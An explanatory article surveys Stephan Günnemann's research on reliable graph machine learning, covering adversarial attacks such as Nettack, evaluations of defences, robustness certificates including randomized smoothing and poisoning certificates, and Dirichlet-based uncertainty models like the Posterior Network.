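# Stephan Günnemann's research on reliable machine learning: robustness, certificates and uncertainty

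## From graph mining to worst-case tests of neural networks

Stephan Günnemann is professor of Data Analytics and Machine Learning at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). He studies when people can rely on programs that learn their behaviour from data, and much of his work deals with graphs. A graph is a set of points (nodes) with links (edges) between them, such as the users of a social network and their friendships. His group names two core directions on its research page: making learning robust and reliable, and handling data whose items depend on one another.

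Günnemann's standard for reliability is fairly strict. In his chapter on robustness in the edited volume *Graph Neural Networks* (2022), he asks that a prediction survive the worst small change to the data, whatever the source of that change. Security is the obvious reason to care, since fraudsters create fake connections to get past credit scoring systems. But he also includes changes that nobody made on purpose. Gene interaction networks, for example, often contain spurious edges, and in scientific uses like this "nature itself might be the adversary". In a footnote he adds that "change" or "perturbation" might be a better word than "attack". Researchers in this field mostly use attacks to measure how robust a model is.

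His second argument concerns what a model has learned. Researchers suppose that neural networks form representations that capture the meaning of their data. If a small change preserves the meaning but flips the prediction, the network had not captured that meaning. For Günnemann, understanding robustness therefore means understanding generalisation, the ability to do well on data outside the training set. The argument assumes that the change preserves the meaning. Anyone can check this by looking at a photograph of a stop sign, but nobody can do the same for a graph of several thousand nodes, and this difficulty is never fully resolved.

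### The early work

Günnemann received his doctorate from RWTH Aachen University in 2012 and spent the next three years at Carnegie Mellon University, first as a postdoctoral fellow and then as a senior researcher, according to the Technical University of Munich (TUM) Institute for Advanced Study. In 2015 he set up a research group at TUM under the Emmy Noether programme, the German Research Foundation's programme for early-career researchers. He has been a professor at TUM since 2016.

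He worked at the time in data mining, the search for patterns in large collections of data, and was already concerned about bad data. *Robust multivariate autoregression for anomaly detection in dynamic product ratings* (Günnemann, Günnemann and Faloutsos, 2014) models how a product's ratings on sites such as Amazon or Yelp change over time. It treats the observed ratings as a mixture of two hidden parts. The first is the users' base behaviour, in which each period's distribution of ratings depends on earlier ones. The second is an anomaly signal, which is zero most of the time but changes when, say, someone attacks the ratings or the product suddenly gets worse.

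*Robust Spectral Clustering for Noisy Data* (Bojchevski, Matkovic and Günnemann, 2017) applies the same idea, clean data plus rare corruption, to spectral clustering. Spectral clustering links each data point to its nearest neighbours, computes certain eigenvectors of the resulting graph, and groups the points by their coordinates in those eigenvectors. A few wrong links can ruin the result. The robust method treats the observed graph as a sum, A = A_good + A_corrupt, and finds both parts during the clustering. It alternates between computing the eigenvectors of the current clean graph and marking as corrupt those edges whose endpoints lie far apart in the new coordinates. To limit deletions, at most θ edges may count as corrupt in total, and every node must keep at least m neighbours. On real data, the method was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than standard spectral clustering.

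In 2017, those two limits, one for the whole graph and one for each node, bounded what an algorithm could repair. Günnemann soon reused them to bound what an adversary could break.

The group's course list changed in a similar way. "Mining Massive Datasets" appears in the winter of 2015/16 and for the last time in the summer of 2019. "Machine Learning for Graphs and Sequential Data" starts a year later, and "Robust Machine Learning" is on the list for the winter of 2025/26. The group had already taught "Robust Data Mining Techniques" in 2017, so its subject seems to have changed more than its interest in robustness.

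### Attacks on graph neural networks

A graph neural network (GNN) predicts properties of nodes or of whole graphs by passing information along edges. The usual test task is node classification: given one large graph and the classes of a few nodes, predict the classes of the rest. In the graph convolutional network (GCN), the standard simple example, each layer replaces a node's features with a weighted average over the node and its neighbours, multiplies by learned weights and applies a nonlinear function σ. With two layers this gives

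Z = softmax( Â σ( Â X W₁ ) W₂ ),

where X holds the node features, Â is a normalised form of the adjacency matrix A (the table of which nodes share an edge), W₁ and W₂ are the learned weights, and Z holds the predicted class probabilities. Each prediction depends on everything within two steps of the node.

It was not obvious beforehand whether this would make GNNs robust or fragile. A prediction that draws on many nodes might average out false data from one of them, or one manipulated node might distort the predictions for all its neighbours.

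Günnemann's chapter puts the question as an optimisation problem. Let Φ(G) be the perturbation set, meaning all the changed versions of a graph G that count as close enough for the prediction to stay the same. The attacker looks for the graph G′ that does the most damage:

maximise O( f(G′; w′) ) over all G′ in Φ(G), where w′ = arg min over w of L( f(G′; w) ).

O is the attacker's objective, for instance the probability of some wrong class for one node, f is the GNN, and L is its training loss. The second half of the formula describes poisoning, in which the graph is changed before training, so the model learns the weights w′ from the corrupted graph. In evasion, the model is trained on the clean graph and its weights stay fixed, so only the first half applies. Poisoning is harder to compute because each candidate graph requires retraining the model. It is also the more natural case when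 the nodes to classify are already in the training graph, as they are in most node classification.

A simple perturbation set that allows only changes of edges is

Φ(G) = { (A′, X) : ‖A − A′‖₀ ≤ Δ, and ‖Aᵢ − A′ᵢ‖₀ ≤ δᵢ for every node i }.

The symbol ‖·‖₀ counts the entries that differ. Δ is the total budget, δᵢ is the budget for node i, and Aᵢ is that node's row of the matrix.

Günnemann gives three reasons why this is harder for graphs than for images. First, an edge is either present or absent, so an attacker cannot change one slightly and follow the gradient, but must search a vast discrete space. Second, the nodes depend on each other, so a change in one place alters predictions elsewhere. Third, there is no obvious measure of how similar two graphs are. Some natural candidates, such as the smallest number of edits that turns one graph into another, are intractable to compute, which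 is largely why researchers settled for counting changed edges.

### Nettack

Günnemann's group developed the first attack of this kind. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, an algorithm that attacks one target node at a time. The paper won the best research paper award at KDD, a leading data mining conference.

It begins by replacing the real model with a simpler one. Removing the nonlinear function σ from the two-layer GCN collapses the two weight matrices into one, and the class scores become Â²XW. The attacker trains this linear model on the clean graph, then tries to increase the target's highest wrong-class score minus its original-class score. Once this difference is positive, the linear model misclassifies the target.

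Nettack searches greedily. It scores every permitted change (adding an edge, removing an edge or flipping a feature) by computing its exact effect on that number. It makes the best change, then scores everything again, until the budget runs out. Changing one edge alters only a few entries of Â², and Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry in constant time. This avoids computing a new matrix product for every score, which would be far too slow. The real GNN then trains on the altered graph, which makes this a poisoning attack.

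Nettack allows a change to edges only if it keeps the degree distribution similar, that is, how many nodes have one neighbour, how many have two and so on. In real networks this distribution often follows a power law, so a statistical test checks whether the old and new degrees could come from the same one. The threshold corresponds to a p-value of 0.95 rather than the usual 0.05, so even weak evidence of a difference rules a change out. Features in the citation data are words in a paper's abstract, and a new word must be one that tends to occur alongside the words already there. Under this rule the most common choices included "probabilistic" and "bayesian", which suit papers on neural networks, whereas without it the algorithm changed words like "david".

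A direct attack changes the target node itself. An indirect or "influencer" attack manipulates only other nodes, in these experiments five random neighbours of the target. It matches the more realistic case of a fraudster who has hijacked a few accounts but not the target account.

Zügner and colleagues tested on three small networks: Cora-ML (2,810 papers) and Citeseer (2,110 papers), both with citations as edges, and PolBlogs (1,222 political blogs from the 2004 US election). In each of five random splits, they attacked 40 nodes that the stand-in had classified correctly. The budget for each attack was the target's degree plus two. After retraining, a GCN still classified the following shares of targets correctly.

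| | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Nettack, direct | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Nettack, through neighbours | 67% | 62% | 86% |
| Random edges to nodes of other classes | 61% | 60% | 36% |

The direct attack almost always succeeded. It also worked on models it was not designed against. Accuracy on Cora-ML fell from 84% to 17% for Column Networks, another neural architecture, and from 82% to 2% for DeepWalk, which learns from the graph's structure without any labels. An attacker who knew only the tenth of the graph nearest the target could still do serious damage. The indirect attack was much weaker and had little effect on PolBlogs.

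These figures may depend on how the attacks were tested. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) reran a set of well-known attacks in more than 453,000 experiments and concluded that the choice of targets and the training of the victim model can completely distort results. They single out Nettack's scheme for selecting targets, which most later work copied. It takes the ten nodes that the model classifies with the most confidence, the ten with the least, and twenty at random. This tends to leave out nodes with many neighbours, which are harder to attack. With a broader choice of targets and only one change allowed, Nettack made a GCN misclassify about 30% of the targets on Cora by evasion and 33% by poisoning.

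That is far below 99%, though the attack budgets explain much of the gap. Nettack's original budget grew with the target's degree, and under that rule only 5% of nodes with more than a hundred neighbours survived. The objection applies more strongly to studies that give every node the same small budget. The qualitative part of the 2018 result still holds, that changing a few well-chosen edges is enough to fool an ordinary GNN. On Cora, changing a single edge is enough for nearly a third of the nodes.

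Poisoning can also lower a model's accuracy across the whole test set, not just mislead it about one node. In his chapter, Günnemann describes a later experiment with Daniel Zügner in which changing 5% of the edges cut overall test accuracy by around 6 to 16 percentage points. On one dataset, the GNN did worse than a plain logistic regression that ignored the graph. The damage was in the learned weights, since a model trained on the poisoned graph performed badly even on the clean one, while a model trained on the clean graph was hardly affected by the poisoned one.

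### Do the defences work?

Other researchers found that Nettack tends to connect the target to nodes with few neighbours and dissimilar features. Such observations led directly to several defences, which either delete edges between dissimilar nodes or smooth the adjacency matrix to remove the kind of irregularity Nettack introduces. In 2022 Günnemann was wary of this approach because a pattern found in one attack may be absent from the next, so a defence that stops Nettack may not stop other attacks. He asked that every defence be tested against an adaptive attack, which is designed for that particular defence.

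By then his group was about to do this on a larger scale. For *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, presented at NeurIPS in 2022, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) sorted 49 published defences into categories. Before running any experiments, they picked seven, usually the most cited in a category. Researchers had commonly computed a harmful graph against an undefended GCN and then tested the defended model on it. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence.

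Some defences took little work to break. Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, so an attacker can use only edges that pass the filter. A first version of this attack took about half an hour. Breaking SVD-GCN took three days. It replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, a blurred copy in which most adversarial edges vanish. The approximation also gives unstable gradients, which make the defence look stronger than it is. The attackers replaced that step with a substitute that has stable gradients and weights each candidate edge by how well it would survive the blurring. They used the substitute to find the most damaging edges, then tested those edges on the original defence. On Cora ML, changing 2% of the edges reduced accuracy to below 24%.

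To compare defences without fixing an attack budget, the study measured the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of changed edges. For attacks on the whole test set, it counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that never uses the graph, because below that level it would be better to ignore the graph. Under adaptive attacks, these areas shrank by 40% on average. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others were not meaningfully better. GRAND, which trains on randomly altered features, and Soft-Median-GDC, which came from Günnemann's own group and replaces the average over neighbours with something closer to a median, kept part of their advantage in some settings, but both gains were smaller than originally reported.

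The attacks on these two relied unusually often on deleting edges, and so did the attack on GNNGuard, a defence that filters out suspicious edges. Günnemann had pointed out in his chapter that filtering only addresses edges the adversary has added. To undo a deletion, a defence would have to guess which of the very many absent edges should be there.

One can object that no real attacker knows the defence in such detail. Mujkanovic and colleagues grant that transferred attacks matter for security for this reason, and Ngo and colleagues left fully adaptive attacks out of their benchmark, arguing that in practice neither side knows the other's method. In that benchmark, Nettack misled GNNGuard on only about 7% of the Cora targets, against 30% for the plain GCN. This result and the adaptive one can both be right, and a company that expects generic fraud may reasonably care about the benchmark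 figure. But if "reliable" means what Günnemann takes it to mean, the adaptive figure is the relevant one, and even that is optimistic if a stronger attack exists that nobody has found. Only a certificate, a proof that no change within the perturbation set alters the prediction, can rule out such an attack.

The study is itself limited because it relies mainly on two graphs, Cora ML and Citeseer, and the ranking of defences differed between them. Most of the defences could not scale to much larger graphs.

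### Graph transformers

For a while, this kind of test did not work on newer architectures such as graph transformers. A graph transformer uses attention, as language models do, to let every node draw on every other node directly. It gets information about the edges from extra inputs called positional encodings, which might record the number of steps between two nodes. These counts are whole numbers that jump when an edge is added, so an attacker has no gradient to follow.

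In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2025), Foth, Gosch and colleagues, including Günnemann, built smooth versions of these components. A smooth version must match the real model exactly on every real graph, vary continuously in between, and require little extra computation. In Graphormer, one of the five architectures they attacked, an edge that exists with probability p receives the length 1/p. An edge that is certain to exist keeps its length of 1, an edge with probability one half has length 2, and a very unlikely edge is so long that it hardly affects any shortest path. When a distance falls between two whole numbers, the model interpolates between its learned values for each.

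The most realistic test was on fake news detection. Each graph in the two datasets is a tree of retweets below a news item, and the model classifies the item as fake or real. The attacker may only add users from other trees as retweeters, which a real campaign could plausibly arrange. Perturbing 2% of the edges in some cases halved a model's accuracy, and the older GCN was more robust than several of the transformers. The Spectral Attention Network, another of the five, was surprisingly robust on these data.

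The results differed by task. On CLUSTER, a set of artificial graphs in which the model must assign nodes to six groups, the transformers were consistently more robust than the older networks at small attack budgets. CLUSTER also raises the earlier problem with Günnemann's argument about meaning. Only one node in each group is labelled, and the attacks mostly changed the edges of those nodes. Cutting off a group's only labelled node changes the task itself, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model failed to understand anything. When Foth and colleagues protected the labelled nodes, the attacks became much weaker.

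Foth and colleagues' most hopeful result came from adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked examples so that it becomes accurate on the worst cases too. This works well for images, and in 2022 Günnemann called it surprising that it did so little against changes to a graph's edges. He left open whether edge changes are special or the attacks used in training had been too weak. Foth and colleagues trained Graphormer, one of the most fragile models in their tests, on their adaptive attacks. It became substantially more robust on both fake news datasets and overtook, by a wide margin, a GCN trained the same way, which gained little. They attribute the difference to the GCN's fixed rule for passing messages, which leaves it few ways to adjust, whereas a transformer can learn which nodes to ignore. If they are right, adversarial training had done little on graphs at least partly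 because of the older architecture. They tried the training only on Graphormer and the GCN, and only against added retweeters, so it is still unclear whether the other four transformers would gain as much.

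## Certificates: proving that a prediction cannot be changed

A stronger attack might still break the Graphormer that Foth and colleagues trained, because no attack can test every possible change to the graph. Cora-ML has almost four million possible edges, and there are about 10⁵⁹ ways to change ten of them.

A certificate covers all changes within a set limit at once. It gives a lower bound on a model's robustness, while a successful attack gives an upper bound. For example, if a certificate holds for two changed edges and an attack succeeds with five, the model withstands at least two changes and at most four. Most certificates are conservative, so a prediction without one may still be safe.

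Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, gave the first such proof for a GNN. Their attacker changes binary node attributes, such as the words in a paper's abstract, within a total budget and a limit per node. The proof depends on how far the attacker can shrink the gap between the predicted class's score and that of any rival. Computing the exact minimum is intractable because the attributes are binary and the network's activation function has a kink. They therefore let attributes take any value between 0 and 1 and replace the kink with straight-line bounds, which leaves a linear program. This relaxed problem allows everything the real attacker can do and more, so if the gap cannot fall below zero there, the prediction is safe. With twelve changes allowed, the method certified fewer than 55% of the nodes on Cora-ML and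 fewer than 20% on Citeseer for an ordinarily trained GCN. It found changes that flipped the prediction for a quarter of the nodes on Cora-ML and two thirds on Citeseer. Training the network to improve the bound quadrupled the certified share on Citeseer with almost no loss of accuracy.

*Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019), published the same year, certifies predictions against changes to a graph's edges. It uses a connection to PageRank, the algorithm that ranks web pages by their links. Both proofs depend on the inner workings of particular models, so they apply to only a few architectures.

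### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works for any classifier. It makes many noisy copies of the input, classifies each one and returns the most common answer. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, which researchers call the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. The certificate is possible because the noisy copies of an input overlap heavily with those of a slightly altered input, so a small change can shift only a limited share of the votes.

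For example, suppose a classifier with two classes takes an input made of bits. Random noise flips each bit with probability 0.2, and the classifier assigns 90% of the noisy copies to the top class. If an attacker flips one bit of the input, the distribution of noisy copies changes only in that bit. The bit has its original value in 80% of the noisy copies of the clean input, but in only 20% of the noisy copies of the attacked input.

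The calculation then assumes the worst about the classifier, namely that the copies it assigns to the top class are those that the attack makes rarest. Of the 0.9 that the top class won, 0.8 therefore consists of copies in which the bit has its original value, and their total probability falls to 0.2. The remaining 0.1 must come from copies with the other value, and each of these becomes four times as likely. After the attack the top class still wins at least

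0.2 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.6

of the votes. This is more than half, so the prediction is safe against any single flip. With two flips, there are three kinds of noisy copy.

| Attacked bits that have their original value | Share of copies, clean input | Share of copies, attacked input |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| One | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Neither | 0.04 | 0.64 |

In the worst case, the top class's 0.9 consists of all the copies in the first row and 0.26 from the second. After the attack, their share falls to 0.04 + 0.26 = 0.30, which is less than half, so the prediction cannot be certified. The classifier may well withstand two flips, but the vote share alone is not enough to prove it. If the top class had won 99% of the copies, it would keep at least 0.84 after two flips and 0.48 after three, just short of a majority.

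In practice, the exact vote share is unknown. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020), which brought the method to GNNs, estimated it from a million noisy copies and used a cautious lower bound, so its certificates hold with 99% probability. The paper also made the calculation much faster. An earlier method sorted the noisy copies into groups whose number could grow with the square of the input size, which is too many for an adjacency matrix. The new method needs only one more group than the number of changed bits, as in the table. On ImageNet photographs, it took 2.5 milliseconds to produce the same guarantees as a calculation that had taken four days.

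Graphs pose another problem, because almost all possible edges are absent. Flipping each entry of Cora-ML's adjacency matrix with a probability of 1% would add about 79,000 random edges, or 28 per node, while the average node has only six. That is too much noise, but much weaker noise would certify very little. Bojchevski and colleagues solved this by using two probabilities, a tiny one for adding an edge or attribute and a large one for deleting it. A paper's attributes are sparse too, since its abstract contains few of the words in the vocabulary. With a single probability of 0.1, they could certify a GCN's predictions against about two attribute changes on average. With probabilities of 0.01 for additions and 0.8 for deletions, the averages rose to 4.9 added or 12.7 deleted attributes. Certifying all test nodes of Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes.

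Certificates were weaker for changes to edges, especially for added edges. A node had only six neighbours on average, so linking it to a few nodes of another class could easily change its prediction. The researchers concluded that none of the GNNs they tested was really robust, particularly to changes in the graph's structure.

Certificates against deletions also help when a fraudster has already added fake edges to the graph. Deleting those edges would restore the clean graph, which nobody has seen. If the certificate covers that many deletions, the prediction is the same as it would have been without the fraud.

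### Certifying many predictions together

A certificate for one node assumes an attacker who concentrates on that node. Counting the certified nodes therefore understates how many predictions would stay the same under an attack on the whole graph, because the worst-case alteration can differ from node to node. An actual attack produces only one altered graph, and an alteration that changes one prediction may not affect another.

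*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) takes this into account. Because each prediction depends only on nearby nodes, the attacker has to divide a limited number of changes between neighbourhoods. For example, a hundred nodes might have neighbourhoods that do not overlap, each with a certificate against three changes, while the attacker can make five. No node has its own certificate against five changes. But flipping any one prediction takes at least four, so the attacker can flip at most one, and at least 99 predictions must survive.

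Real neighbourhoods overlap, so Schuchardt and colleagues use an optimisation program to find the division of the attacker's budget that leaves the fewest nodes certified. To save time, they let the attacker make fractional changes, which can only make the result more cautious. On Citeseer, the average number of attribute deletions they could certify rose from 7 to 352. This average weights each budget by the share of nodes that remain certified under it. The program took about 0.3 seconds.

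The larger number, however, only bounds how many predictions an attacker can change in total, and offers no extra protection to any particular node. A bank can use it to judge how much of its fraud detection would survive an attack, but a customer worried about a single decision still needs the individual certificate. The method also loses its advantage when the attacker can add edges, because a new edge can bring any node into any neighbourhood, so any change could affect any prediction.

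### Poisoned training data

All of these certificates are for a trained model with fixed weights, whereas a certificate against poisoning also has to cover the training. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) show in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* that poisoning one label can cut a GCN's accuracy by 50% on the Karate Club network, a small social network that researchers often use as an example.

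Günnemann's group found one way in through a mathematical result about very wide networks. As the layers of a network grow wider, its training becomes more predictable, and in the limit of infinite width a fixed table of numbers describes it completely. This table is the neural tangent kernel. Its entry Qᵢⱼ measures how strongly a training step on node j moves the output for node i. With a suitable loss function, training the infinitely wide network gives the same result as training a support vector machine, an older and much simpler kind of classifier, with this kernel. For two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the prediction for a node t is the sign of

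p = Σᵢ yᵢ αᵢ Qₜᵢ,

where the sum runs over the labelled nodes, yᵢ is a node's label and αᵢ is the weight that training gives it.

In *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) turned this into a certificate. Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so a set of equations and inequalities describes its solution exactly. They replaced the training step in the attacker's problem with these conditions, which gives a mixed-integer linear program, a standard optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. If no permitted change can reverse the sign of p, the prediction is safe.

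They assume the attacker makes small changes to node features, which also alters the kernel. They could only bound each entry of the kernel separately, so the certificate is valid but loose, and it gets looser as the changes get larger. They tested it on the two largest classes of Cora-ML, with ten labelled nodes per class and 1,215 unlabelled ones, and on a similar network of Wikipedia articles with 4,640 unlabelled nodes. Some predictions could still be certified even when the attacker could slightly alter every labelled node. The GNNs did better here than a plain network that ignores the edges.

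Sabanayagam and colleagues then considered an attacker who changes only labels. Labels do not enter the kernel, so the certificate needed no approximation and was exact. If it fails, some set of wrong labels changes the prediction. On the same two classes of Cora-ML, with 5% of the labels wrong, 79% of test nodes were both correctly classified and certified for the best GNN, compared with 53% for another GNN and 23% for the network without edges.

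With only twenty labelled nodes, 5% is a single label. When each prediction was considered separately, none was safe against four wrong labels in any of the networks. The collective certificate gives more encouraging results because the attacker must choose one set of wrong labels for the whole test set. Across 50 sampled test nodes, more than 40% of the predictions were safe against four wrong labels in all the GNNs shown. This share hardly fell as the number of wrong labels increased further, and the researchers do not know why.

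Both methods have two serious limitations. The proofs are for infinitely wide networks. For a real network, they hold only with high probability and only if the network is wide enough. Both methods also require much more computation as the number of labels grows. The exact label certificate adds three yes-or-no variables to the program for every labelled node, and the time to solve such programs can grow exponentially with the number of these variables.

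In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the limit of that certificate at 100 to 200 labels, too few for even their smallest dataset. Their own method applies to networks of any width. It splits the training labels into groups, trains a separate network on each and takes a majority vote, so one wrong label can change at most one vote. If 50 of 80 networks choose the top class and 29 the runner-up, no ten wrong labels can change the result.

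Other researchers had already done this for images. With 1,000 groups, they certified half of the predictions on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, against 392 wrong labels. But CIFAR-10 has 50,000 labelled images, and Cora-ML has far fewer labels. Splitting them into 80 groups leaves about ten in each, for seven classes, and accuracy falls from 79% to around 40%. Splitting the edges is no better. With more than 50 groups, hardly any connections remain, and the networks do about as well as one that never uses edges and so can't be attacked through them.

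Gosch, Chen and colleagues therefore fill in the missing data. Within each group, they first spread the known labels along the edges to neighbouring nodes, then train a network and add its most confident predictions as labels. To replace missing edges, they connect nodes that a first network confidently places in the same class. Each group uses only its own share of the data that an attacker might have changed, so one wrong label still affects only one vote. This brought accuracy back to about 80% for label poisoning, 76% for changed edges and 67% for both together. They used up to 500 groups for labels and 800 for edges. A vote among 800 networks can withstand at most 400 changed edges, and the share of certified predictions falls well before that.

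The method relies on linked nodes usually belonging to the same class. It also assumes that the attacker cannot change the node features, which determine the group each label or edge goes into. The label certificate works on large citation networks such as ogbn-arxiv, but predicting new edges in them takes too much computation.

In a backdoor attack, someone poisons the training data and later also alters the input at test time, for instance by adding a pattern that the model has learned to react to. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues cover a version of this for node features. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, offer a more general approach that combines noise during training with noise at test time. Differential privacy limits how much a change to the data can affect a random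 procedure M:

Pr[M(X) ∈ B] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ B] + δ

for neighbouring datasets X and X′ and every possible set of outcomes B. The example with one flipped bit has the same form, with e^ε = 4 and δ = 0, because the flip makes no noisy copy more than four times as likely. Privacy researchers have good tools for adding up such limits over many noisy steps. Saxena and colleagues use them to obtain one guarantee for the whole process from training to prediction. They tested it on images of handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, so its value for graphs is still open.

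### Is it the right perturbation set?

A certificate guarantees that a prediction stays the same, which is only desirable if the correct answer stays the same too. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023), Gosch, Sturm and colleagues checked this on artificial graphs. They had generated the graphs from a known statistical model, so they could determine a node's correct class even after its edges had changed. They used Nettack's original budget, which allows as many edge changes as the node's degree plus two. In one setting, this was enough to change the correct class of 99.4% of the target nodes. Even much smaller budgets often allowed such changes.

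With a budget of five edge changes, an attacker can remove all three neighbours of a node and connect it to two nodes from another class. If edges carry any information about the class, a good classifier should then change its prediction. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues call a model that does not do so over-robust. A certificate covering all changes within this budget would prove that the model makes a mistake.

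This is a serious problem for certificates against changed edges. Bojchevski and colleagues limit only the total number of changes, so an attacker may make all of them at one node. Six deletions are enough to disconnect an average node in Cora-ML. Limits per node help, but the 2023 results suggest they would have to be very strict. Nobody can check how strict on real graphs, because the correct class after a change is unknown. Certificates against label poisoning are less affected, since a wrong label on a training node does not change the correct class of the test node.

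The set of changes that a certificate covers can also be too small. A fraudster who opens new accounts adds nodes to the graph, and a certificate that covers only labels and the edges of existing nodes does not protect against this. In *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025), Li, Pang and colleagues, who work outside Günnemann's group, allow an attacker to manipulate nodes, features and edges arbitrarily. Gosch, Chen and colleagues reply that the resulting guarantees against changed edges have no practical use because they are worse than the accuracy of a network that ignores edges.

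Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues defend the assumption of small changes on similar grounds. No certificate is possible if an attacker can rewrite every labelled node without limit. Limiting the size of each change lets them certify some predictions even when the attacker can alter all the labelled nodes. This is a good reason to study small changes, but real attackers may not keep to them. The assumption is more plausible for accidental errors, which Günnemann also has in mind, because nobody is trying to get around the limit.

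## Uncertainty: models that report what they do not know

A certificate can prove that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be a guess, so users also need to know how much evidence the model had for it.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the data and remains even if more is collected, such as the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin or a scrawled digit that could be a 0 or a 6. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of evidence, so more data could reduce it. It arises, for example, when a model trained on digits receives a picture of a shoe.

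An ordinary classifier might predict 50:50 in both situations. A Dirichlet distribution can represent the difference because it is a distribution over the class probabilities. It has one parameter α_c for each class, which works like a count of observations, and the predicted probability of a class is α_c divided by the sum of all parameters, α₀. The parameters (50, 50) and (1, 1) both give a prediction of 50:50. With (50, 50), the probability of a class has a variance of only about 0.0025, so it very probably lies between 40% and 60%. With (1, 1), the variance is 0.083, and every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

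### The Posterior Network

Some earlier Dirichlet-based models learned to give high counts to familiar data and low counts to unfamiliar data, so they needed examples of unfamiliar data during training, but nobody can list in advance everything a model might encounter. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) removed the need for such examples in *Posterior Network*.

Their model first uses an ordinary neural network, the encoder, to turn the input into a short vector z. For each class c it then estimates P(z | c), the density of that class's training examples around z. It does this with a normalizing flow, a learned function that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one while the total probability stays at one. From the densities it calculates

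β_c = N_c · P(z | c) and α_c = 1 + β_c,

where N_c is the number of training examples in class c, β_c is called a pseudo-count, and the 1 is a prior that treats all classes alike. The class probabilities α_c/α₀ give the aleatoric uncertainty, which is highest when they are equal. The total α₀ gives the epistemic uncertainty, which is high when α₀ is low. An input halfway between two well-known classes might receive pseudo-counts of (49, 49) and therefore the parameters (50, 50). An input far from all training data receives almost nothing, which leaves (1, 1).

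The method works because each density must add up to one over the whole space. A high density around the training examples leaves little elsewhere, so the model's uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs, even though it was not trained on any.

Charpentier and colleagues tested this on Sensorless Drive, a dataset with 49 measurements per example, by leaving two of its 11 classes out of the training data. They scored how well α₀ separated the unknown classes from the known ones, where 100 means perfect separation. The Posterior Network scored 88.7, an ensemble of separately trained networks 50.6, and earlier Dirichlet-based models between 31 and 38. The result was less clear when a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs was tested on pictures of house numbers. α₀ scored 77.7, but the highest class probability, which is supposed to measure aleatoric uncertainty, scored slightly higher at 80.2,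 so the two kinds of uncertainty are less separate in practice than in the formulas.

Outside researchers had already cast doubt on density estimates by showing that generative models that estimate the density of whole images sometimes fail to recognise unfamiliar ones. One such model, Glow, could not tell CIFAR-10 from those same house numbers. Charpentier and colleagues reply that they estimate densities only for a short vector of features that matter to the classification, and separately for each class. Their own result on the house numbers supports this reply. But Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Graph Posterior Network* that the encoder will probably drop any feature that does not help with the task, and the model then can't detect that this feature is unusual.

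The pseudo-counts also look more exact than they are. Each depends on a density, which is not a number of observations, and stretching the space of vectors z would lower every count without changing the data. The counts also depend on the training objective, one part of which rewards confidence on the training data while another favours spread-out distributions. The theory weights the two parts equally. Charpentier and colleagues gave the second a weight of 0.00001, but found that the results hardly depended on it. The detection scores are good evidence that unfamiliar inputs rank as more uncertain than familiar ones, but because they measure only this ranking, they do not support reading α₀ = 100 as "about a hundred similar cases".

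### Evidence from neighbours

On a graph, a node's neighbours are evidence too. Stadler and colleagues first calculate pseudo-counts for each node from its own features alone, and then spread them along the edges:

β′_c(v) = Σᵤ Π(v, u) · β_c(u).

The weight Π(v, u) measures how important node u is to node v. These weights come from a version of PageRank and add up to one for each v. Adding the prior of 1 gives the Dirichlet parameters as before.

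Suppose a paper's abstract provides no evidence and two neighbours share all the weight equally. If both have pseudo-counts of (98, 0), the paper also gets (98, 0), and the model is confident about it. If one has (98, 0) and the other (0, 98), the paper gets (49, 49), so the model has plenty of evidence, but the evidence conflicts. Stadler and colleagues had stated this behaviour as axioms and proved that their model satisfies them. Confident neighbours should reduce a node's epistemic uncertainty, and neighbours that disagree should raise its aleatoric uncertainty. The prediction for a node without neighbours should depend only on that node's features, and be more uncertain the more unusual they are.

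They again left some classes out of the training data and checked whether the model was more uncertain about nodes from those classes. In the table, a score of 50 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect.

| | Own features only | After spreading | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 81.0 | 86.3 | 83.2 |
| Amazon Photos | 76.6 | 92.0 | 88.5 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 62.2 | 74.8 | 72.4 |

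Spreading helps here because nodes of an unknown class tend to link to each other, but it makes detection harder when only a single node is abnormal. When Stadler and colleagues replaced a node's features with strong random noise on Cora-ML, the estimate from the node's own features detected every case, while the estimate after spreading scored 56.5. By then, information from the neighbours had largely corrected the predictions, and the model classified 82% of these nodes correctly, compared with 17 to 21% for the other methods. Which estimate to use depends on whether the user wants to find bad data or to know if the prediction is still usable.

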